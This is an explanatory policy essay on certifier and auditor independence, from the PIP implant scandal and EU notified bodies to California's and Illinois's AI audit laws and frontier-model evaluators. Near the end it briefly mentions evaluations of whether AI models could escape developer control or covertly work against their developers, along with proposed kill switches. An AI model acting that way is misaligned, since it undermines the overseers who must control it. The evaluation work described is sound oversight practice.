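Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, but found no sign that the silicone was toxic. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

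The German company TÜV Rheinland had been PIP's notified body since 1997, responsible for assessing its quality system. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and always told PIP in advance. Mas told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. In those years TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

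Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her PIP implants removed after the fraud came to light, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of TÜV Rheinland. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

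An auditor who sees only what the client has prepared is unlikely to find such evidence. Nothing shows that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud, so the case does not fit the formula in the first section, which assumes that the certifier knows the client has failed. But the same incentives can affect how hard a certifier looks. Asking for invoices takes time and may annoy the client. If no rule requires the certifier to ask, it can skip this step and truthfully report that it found nothing wrong.

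### Who pays when a certificate is wrong?

The EU court ruled that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them. PIP was insolvent, so its victims had good reason to pursue the certifier.

In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had not broken any duty. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients if it broke its duties.

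French courts were more sympathetic to the victims, though not consistently. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that in 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest court revived the case in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered it to pay 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each, or €60 million in total.

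For TÜV Rheinland, the cost of a bad certificate (L in the formula) depended on the country where the victim sued, and courts were still deciding it more than ten years after the last implant left the factory. A penalty this slow and uncertain is a weak deterrent. But if certifiers were liable for everything, they might refuse to assess unusual devices or concentrate on paperwork that would protect them in court.

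### Stricter rules for medical devices

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017, largely in response to PIP. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, but the regulation adds several safeguards:

- Experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority to assess each organisation that wants to become a notified body.
- Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year, and at least once every five years without warning.
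- They may not advise manufacturers on their devices, and assessors' pay may not depend on the result.
- A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- Notified bodies must publish their standard fees and their top managers' declarations of interest.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals.

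The surprise audits address the trick that PIP used. They also settle a question that the Schmitt ruling had left open. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* had reported doubts about whether notified bodies still needed to make such visits. The joint assessments make it harder for one country's lenient officials to let a weak certifier into the whole market. Published fees are less useful for judging independence, because they do not show how much of a body's income comes from one client.

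The stricter rules created a shortage of certifiers. Roughly 80 bodies were certifying medical devices when the PIP scandal broke. On 16 December 2019, five months before the new regulation was due to apply, DEKRA's Dutch branch became only the eighth body designated under it (Brennan 2019, *Number 8*). The EU postponed the regulation by a year when the pandemic began. A sister regulation on diagnostic tests had even fewer certifiers. GMP-Publishing's *IVDR* lists five in June 2021, including two DEKRA bodies and TÜV Rheinland.

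Manufacturers commonly waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures. They caused some of the delay themselves by sending in incomplete applications. In 2023 the EU gave them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to replace their old certificates. Meanwhile, some companies dropped products that were no longer worth certifying, and doctors warned of shortages of devices for children with rare heart defects. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50.

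A shortage of certifiers can help their independence, because a manufacturer that would have to wait a year in another body's queue can't easily respond to a refusal by going elsewhere. This lowers d in the formula. But it is a harmful way to make certifiers independent, partly because patients have to wait for devices stuck in the queue.

### What the AI Act requires of notified bodies

The AI Act's main independence rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 31*, require a notified body to be independent of the provider paying for the assessment (the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name), of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The last requirement would have ruled out the American plan for hospitals to test clinical AI that competes with their own.

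Under the AI Act, a notified body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although they may use such systems for their own operations. The Act also bars them from doing anything that might conflict with their independence, and specifically mentions consultancy. It does not define consultancy or set a cooling-off period, so accreditors and national authorities will probably apply the ISO rules, which usually require a two-year wait. A notified body must also carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

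Article 28 of the AI Act requires the national authorities that designate notified bodies to avoid conflicts of interest with them. Officials who assess an applicant may not decide whether to designate it, and the authorities may not assess AI systems themselves or sell consultancy. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of 14 countries' plans, found that governments mostly gave these and other AI Act duties to existing institutions. That saves time, but an office experienced in overseeing lift certifiers may struggle to judge whether a certifier understands facial recognition.

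The assessment goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system, and returns later for surveillance. It can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It has to decide whether a particular product meets the law's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

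The AI Act leaves out several safeguards that the EU introduced after PIP. It requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced, and it does not limit how long a body can keep the same client. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, but the Act does not require the bodies to publish their fees, and the public would not learn how often a body refuses a certificate.

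### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems do not need to be assessed by a notified body. The AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including employment, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires an outside assessment in only one of them, biometrics, and only in some cases. The listed biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by physical traits, or infer their emotions.

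| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other non-biometric areas | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider doesn't fully apply them | A notified body of the provider's choice |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if an outside assessment is necessary | A public supervisory authority |
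| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The vendor of hiring software from the first section would therefore assess its own system in Europe. It would have to meet many more requirements there than in New York. But an older applicant would have less independent assurance, because employers in New York need an outside bias audit. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Experience with medical devices suggests that this condition could delay an extension for years.

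The number of biometric systems that need an outside check will depend on official standards. In June 2026 Europe's standards organisations approved the first standard written for the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It covers quality management, so a provider probably can't avoid a notified body by following it alone. Each further standard will make self-assessment easier. Standards for a new technology are useful, but it is odd that publishing one can remove the outside examiner, who would be well placed to tell whether companies are applying it properly.

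### Accredited but not yet designated

In March 2026, two large certifiers announced that the Dutch accreditor had approved them to assess biometric AI. DEKRA (2026) said it was the first and was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" under the Act. That overstated its position, because a member state must also designate a body before its certificates count. BSI (2026) made its announcement six days later and described its accreditation as temporary.

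The designation of notified bodies for AI was moving slowly. When the Commission proposed changes to the Act, it was still planning to write guidelines on the procedure, according to a document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange papers. In 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could begin only after further European and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027.

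Certifiers were already selling related services. In October, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A provider may learn a lot from such a scheme, but customers could easily mistake its certificate for the one the law requires.

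### What the 2026 delay changes

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties for biometrics, hiring and the other listed areas start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

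The delay gives authorities time to designate certifiers but leaves more systems outside the rules. A system on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches an emotion recognition system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model to private customers without a certificate, while a company that waits until January 2028 may need one from a notified body.

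The Omnibus also makes it easier for existing certifiers to move into AI. A body that certifies medical devices, for example, can assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act. It must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for the AI Act and the product law if the product law allows this.

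That deadline falls only about six months before the product duties begin. The first eight designations under the Medical Device Regulation took more than two years from when applications opened. Team-NB complained that legislators had let almost two years pass without enabling designation, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but the medical device queue shows their concern is reasonable.

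Another change will have the Commission choose the certifier for some high-risk systems. Its AI Office will be responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, and of those that are part of very large online platforms. The Commission must give this work to notified bodies, which will act on its behalf, though the provider pays them directly. The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if a body performs badly.

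This resembles the US Senate's 2010 plan for credit ratings. The provider can't reward a lenient body by choosing it again, so most of the pressure that comes with the fee disappears, even though fees aren't pooled. But the body now has a reason to please the Commission. For now this will cover few systems, because biometrics is the only listed area that can require an outside assessment.

### The auditors of large online platforms

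The EU has more experience with compulsory audits of online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates for children or elections. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

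The platform chooses its auditor, but the Act sets three specific limits on their relationship:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit starts, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it ends.
- It may not carry out these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

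The audits are annual, so the 12 months after one audit overlap with the 12 months before the next. An auditor that keeps the client can therefore never sell it related advice. This limit is stricter than the one on American hospital accreditors. The limit on tenure will have no effect until the 2030s.

The ban covers only services related to the audit, so a large firm may still earn a great deal from the platform in other ways. EY did the first audits of Google's and Meta's services, and it also audits both parent companies' financial accounts. A negative opinion on either company's content moderation could put a much larger contract at risk. In the same round, which the companies published in late 2024, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia.

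Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, academics at Oxford, warned of this kind of dependence in 2021, before the Act became law. They argued that a few very rich platforms would buy audits from a small group of firms, which could lead to capture. But large accounting firms have the staff to audit a company of Google's size, and few independent specialists do.

The published reports show that the audits varied a lot. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova et al., 2026) examined how auditors had checked platforms' compliance with duties on recommendation algorithms and on advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive data. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the auditors' assessments of AI systems. The paper suggests creating simulated users and recording what the algorithms show them, to test a platform's behaviour without relying on its explanations. Some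 auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although an independent opinion would have been especially useful there.

The Act does not define compliance in detail for many of these duties, so weak audits may partly reflect vague rules. The Commission can compare the reports with its own investigations, which it funds through a levy on the platforms of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the first levies on Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its calculation method. The court left the levies in force temporarily so the Commission could correct this.

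The preamble to the Omnibus makes these audits, along with the platforms' own risk assessments, the first point of entry for assessing AI systems built into the platforms' services. The AI Office can still investigate such a system itself, but if it starts from an auditor's report that only describes the platform's policies, it will know little about how the system affects its users.

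## California's laws on AI auditors

California has begun by regulating AI auditors, whereas the EU's AI Act requires outside assessments of some AI systems. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for auditors but don't require companies to hire them. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain AI audits to join a public register. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

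Designation as an IVO is a form of accreditation, because the agency must judge whether the auditor is competent and independent. Registration is closer to a licence, because from 2029 nobody may sell the audits without it, although auditors only have to supply information and pay a fee to register.

### How a legal shield became a piece of evidence

SB 813 originally offered protection from lawsuits as a reward for certification. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given the developer, and any company that used the product, a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional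 misconduct.

The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified AI for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held the company or the developer liable. The staff argued that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified products, because nobody could then show that they had caused harm on purpose.

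The staff also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards. Immunity would have made this temptation unusually strong. Suppose a developer has a 40 per cent chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit. A certificate that guarantees immunity saves it $20 million on average, so it will pay a lot for one and leave any certifier that refuses to issue one. The bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was loss of its designation, which kept L in the earlier formula low. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the AI industry.

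Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that immunity was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, and the court could decide whether those standards were good enough. Child safety and technology groups wanted the immunity removed entirely. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, also opposed the bill, despite the immunity. They complained that the bill left industry out of the certifying bodies, and the Chamber thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve those bodies.

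The author, Senator Jerry McNerney, weakened the shield after these objections. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the later versions.

| Version | Who would designate certifiers | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amended after the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Court presumes that the developer took due care, unless evidence contradicts this |
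| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using criteria from a new commission | None stated |
| Amended in July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same |

The presumption in the second version was fairly weak. It protected only developers, and the injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. McNerney removed the presumption when he took the attorney general out of the bill.

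The final wording came from a list of amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which attributes the amendments only to "stakeholder feedback". This wording gives developers little more than the plaintiffs' lawyers said developers already had. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. If the audit in the example cut the developer's chance of losing from 40 to 35 per cent, it would be worth $2.5 million to the developer instead of $20 million.

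The clause also refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to the result. Even if the auditor found serious faults, a developer could point out that it had commissioned an audit, but the injured person's lawyers would surely want to show the jury those faults. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Until a court rules on it, developers will not know how much a voluntary audit would help them in a lawsuit.

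### What an IVO has to show

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not mention certificates. An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must at least consider whether an applicant has suitable technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

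SB 813 allows the assessed company to pay the independent verification organization (IVO) at "reasonable market rates", but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. The AI company still chooses its IVO. In Gujarat, a flat fee would not have made auditors honest while factories could choose them.

An IVO must also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or on that company's affiliates. The phrase covers an IVO whose managers report to the developer, and perhaps one that cannot function without the developer's staff, but it does not mention financial dependence. An IVO that gets 80 per cent of its income from one developer might fail another criterion, that "financial relationships do not impact the judgment" of the IVO. However, the law sets no limit like the EU's 15 per cent threshold for financial auditors.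 The agency could add a limit when it writes the criteria, and probably should, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and an IVO that specialises in them will struggle to find many clients.

Every year, an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If an IVO started with grants from several foundations and two years later got most of its money from a single developer, it would have to describe the change, but the law does not expressly require it to give amounts. The law also does not require anyone to publish the report, and the IVO may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

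The annual reports will reveal little about how strict an IVO is, because they do not have to include how many assessments it did, how many went badly for the client or how many clients left. The final law also dropped a provision in the earlier versions for certifiers to report on whether existing methods were adequate to control AI's risks.

### What the register will contain

AB 1405 applies to "covered" AI audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The hiring vendor from the first section might commission one to check that its software follows California's employment rules. An audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not necessarily count, because that standard is not state law. A test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon would count only if a state law made it part of compliance.

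This narrow scope matters because hardly anyone has been required to buy such an audit. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in California, despite several attempts. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the final law omitted this requirement.

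CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law. Each registered auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it carries out audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in at most 500 words
- its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate

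The agency will publish all of this, along with a registration number and a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor. The auditor must show the number in its advertisements. Auditors may redact trade secrets from their procedures, and they do not have to list their clients, owners, fees or income from advice.

The audit report goes to the client. It must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, anything within the scope that the auditor did not examine, and any serious gaps in the auditor's access. This would be very useful to an employer deciding whether to buy the hiring software, because the report would have to disclose if the vendor had withheld its data on older applicants. But the law does not entitle the employer, or an applicant the software rejected, to see the report.

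Anyone can use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. Audit firms may not punish employees for reporting misconduct or use employment contracts to stop them. This is probably the most useful protection, because employees know whether they examined the evidence. If an audit firm signed hundreds of identical reports, as in the allegations about Delve, someone on its staff could tell the agency without leaking documents.

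The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, but it doesn't have to publish or investigate them. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's, or for a second team to repeat a sample of the work, as in Gujarat.

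### Can an auditor also advise its client?

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not evaluate its own work, including anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. It also may not carry out an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. AB 1405 has no list of forbidden services and no general ban on consulting, so whether an auditor may advise a client depends on these two rules.

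Applied to the hiring vendor, these rules seem to give the following results.

| What the auditor did for the vendor | Can it carry out the audit? |
|---|---|
| Designed or ran the tests for age bias that the audit covers | No, however long ago it did so |
| Suggested improvements in last year's audit report | Probably |
| Advised on an unrelated payroll system for a small fee | Probably |
| Gave unrelated advice worth several times the audit fee | Depends on how the agency interprets the general rule |
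| Nothing, but a sister company designed the hiring system | Unclear; the general rule may forbid it |

AB 1405's ban on self-review has no time limit, so it is stricter than ISO's rules for certifiers, which usually allow an audit after two years. The law is much vaguer about unrelated advice than Sarbanes-Oxley or the EU's cap on non-audit income. It does not clearly stop an auditor from earning $300,000 a year in advisory income, which was enough to make a false pass profitable in the formula from the first section.

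However, one sentence in the law may help a strict regulator. It says that reasonable pay for a covered audit does not by itself create a forbidden interest, but it gives no such assurance about pay for anything else. The agency could therefore treat large advisory fees as a threat to independence. It can also adopt further professional standards, which might include a cap or a list of banned services.

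The law also requires the report to describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably fix each fault. ISO forbids certifiers of AI management systems to give this kind of specific advice. California's rule will help a small company that doesn't know how to correct its bias tests. But the same auditor may return a year later and have to judge whether its own suggestion worked. If the auditor designed the new tests, the self-review ban should apply, but the difference between describing a remedy and designing one will be hard to police.

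The limits on employment are weaker than in the first drafts. An individual may not look for or accept a job with the client while working on its audit, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the client in the matters under audit. The 2025 versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor can start negotiating with the client the day after the audit ends. Auditors who hope to move to an AI company, where the pay is likely to be higher, will have a reason to make a good impression during the audit.

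### The exemption for accountants

Accountants must register like other AI auditors. But the law treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they do the audit under the profession's attestation standards and follow the profession's own independence rules, which include the AICPA's ethics code. A similar exemption applies to the rules on what the audit report must contain.

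A good argument for this is that accountants already have detailed rules on independence, and a second, overlapping set would add cost without necessarily adding protection. The existing rules also restrict self-review, but they mostly leave firms to judge difficult cases themselves, and they govern the SOC 2 reports at the centre of the Delve affair.

The exemption also seems to cover any professional standards the agency adds, because its power to add them is part of the same list of independence rules that accountants are treated as meeting. If the agency banned auditors from selling AI consulting to their clients, a specialist firm with 20 employees would have to obey, but the largest accounting firms, which are likely to have the most consulting to sell, could apparently rely on the AICPA's code instead.

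If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board specialises in accountants, so it may be better at judging their conduct, but it would also have to understand AI. The law is unclear on whether the agency could remove an accountant from the register if the board decided to take no action.

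### Who controls the money

Registration fees will go into a new AI Auditors Registration Fund. The agency sets the fee each year and may not charge more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It can spend the money only after the Legislature approves the spending.

This protects the agency from individual auditors. Auditors must pay to stay in business, and none can cut the agency's budget by leaving for a more lenient register. But the Legislature can leave the money in the fund, and the governor can reduce individual spending items in the state budget. If either did so, auditors would keep paying while the agency lacked staff to investigate complaints about them.

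The power to charge fees under AB 1405 does not expire, unlike the State Bar of California's power to charge most of its fee. A veto like Governor Wilson's in 1997 therefore could not stop the fees from being collected, though it could still stop them from being spent. The PCAOB's levy is better protected because Congress does not have to appropriate it.

Fees may not cover the costs at first. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, partly paid from the state's general budget. To cover $5 million, 500 registered auditors would have to pay $10,000 each, but if only 50 registered, the fee would be $100,000 each, which would drive out small firms. The state could subsidise the register to prevent this, but the agency would then depend even more on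 the Legislature.

SB 813 has no fund. Earlier versions let the state charge IVOs for the cost of supervising them, but the final law does not, so supervision will have to compete for money with everything else in the agency's budget.

The agency also belongs to the governor's administration. The commission in the June 2026 version would have had seven members with four-year terms, five of them appointed by the governor. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the Legislature to choose a meaningful share of the members, and McNerney agreed to let each house choose one. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. The final law has no commission. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it makes the decisions itself.

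The working groups may well bring in more expertise than seven commissioners could. But a governor who wanted to please or punish an AI company could more easily influence an agency than a commission with fixed terms and some members chosen by the Legislature. The agency also contains the state's Department of Technology, which keeps an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state bodies use. An IVO that criticised one of those systems would be criticising the government that decides whether the IVO keeps its designation.

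### Who supported the laws

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent assessment of AI, sponsored SB 813 from the beginning. In 2025 it told the Senate committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them. Opponents said it was unclear whether any other organisation in the country could meet the requirements. Fathom was asking the state to create a market that it hoped to enter, though it may also sincerely believe in the idea. The bill as then written would have made its certificates extremely valuable. Fathom has less to gain from the final law, because the legal benefit of an audit is small and the agency does not have to designate anybody by a fixed date.

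Audit firms mostly welcomed regulation of their own business. The audit firm BABL AI supported AB 1405, California's AI auditor enrollment bill (Werner, 2025), and Eticas, which audits algorithms, supported SB 813. The firms' support does not show that the rules are strict, because official registration makes an auditor look more credible and keeps unregistered rivals out. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, backed both bills (Omidyar Network, 2026).

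The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups also opposed it, writing in a joint letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and too few resources for complicated audits. They wanted auditors to have proper credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee used this as an argument for regulating auditors before requiring audits. That order is reasonable, but it means the register may open before the auditors on it have much work.

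In 2026 the Chamber opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, and TechNet opposed it outright. TechNet pointed to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies would face incompatible standards in different states.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was registered as a supporter or opponent of the bill in July 2026. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the country should develop third-party testing gradually. By June 2026, it wanted mandatory testing of the most capable models by evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. It also suggested government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent, whereas SB 813 lets developers pay their own assessors. Both companies publicly supported a stricter bill in Illinois.

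### Newsom's executive order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
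| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Recommend further changes to the law | None | 16 November 2026 |

The Mondaq summary also lists 1 December 2027 for the register but elsewhere gives 1 May, apparently a mix-up with the deadline for IVOs. An executive order cannot change the legal date on which registration becomes compulsory, so auditors should have 13 months to register before the ban on unregistered audits begins.

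The scheme depends heavily on the governor. For example, Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the 2027 deadlines, and his successor could withdraw the order. That would do fairly little harm, because the agency would still have to meet the later dates in the laws.

The order also asked the agency and the state's emergency office to work with outside experts on stronger rules. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, they had to consider placing IVOs inside leading AI companies' laboratories, having IVOs verify the safety documents these companies must already file, and requiring an emergency "kill switch" that IVOs would test regularly. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down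 their models.

He released the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would have the state set minimum safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI in designing its own successors. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes these measures as policy recommendations, so they do not bind companies unless legislators act on them.

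Compulsory testing would strengthen the 2026 laws. An auditor removed from the register or stripped of IVO status would lose a large amount of guaranteed business, so L would rise. But companies forced to buy a test may care more about passing it than about what it finds, as Gujarat's factories did. If they could still choose their own testers, the weak limits on financial dependence would matter far more than in a voluntary scheme.

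### Illinois requires the audit itself

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly committee, the bill is much like California's SB 53 but adds a major requirement that developers of the most advanced models, if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply.

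| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | Yes, every year, if it is large enough |
| Who hires the auditor? | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| What can the auditor see? | Must report gaps in its access | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Who receives the findings? | The client | The client, and state officials on request |
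| What can the public see? | Details of the auditor | A summary of the audit |

An Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any serious departures from the law and list everyone who worked on the audit. It must also describe how it handles conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts those people have. A state official reading the report could learn that the lead auditor used to work for the developer, which California's register would not show.

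The developer writes the public summary, which gives it some room to play down bad findings. But a misleading summary is risky because the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. California's laws don't give officials similar routine access to audit reports.

The two approaches could work together. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements if they meet its own, so a developer might use much of one audit in both states. A discussion draft of a federal law, by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine the two more directly. A federal centre would license IVOs and set their conflict-of-interest rules. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year but would still choose which one.

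## Evaluators of the most capable AI models

Only a few organisations could carry out the audits that Illinois's bill and the federal draft would require of leading AI developers. Most are less than five years old, and several refuse fees from the companies they examine. They still depend on those companies, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or escape its developer's control. Some evaluators also examine the developer's safeguards. Evaluators usually publish a report instead of a certificate because there is no accepted standard for a model to pass.

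### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to METR, donations pay for most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office pays for a small part. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

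Donors can have conflicts too. METR lists money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's stated rule on donations covers companies' employees but not their shareholders. Nothing suggests that Tallinn has tried to influence METR, and he funded research on the dangers of AI long before Anthropic existed.

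Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers, charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses contingent fees and takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, but its published rules do not mention selling software to companies it evaluates.

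Irregular is a for-profit company that tests AI models mainly for their ability to hack. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its customers. In 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, so it probably has much more to lose from bad news about OpenAI than to gain from Irregular's reputation for honesty.

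Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI promotes standards for audits but does not carry them out. Its donors include Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, and some current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. METR would not accept donations from the current employees.

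| Evaluator | Main income | Access to companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
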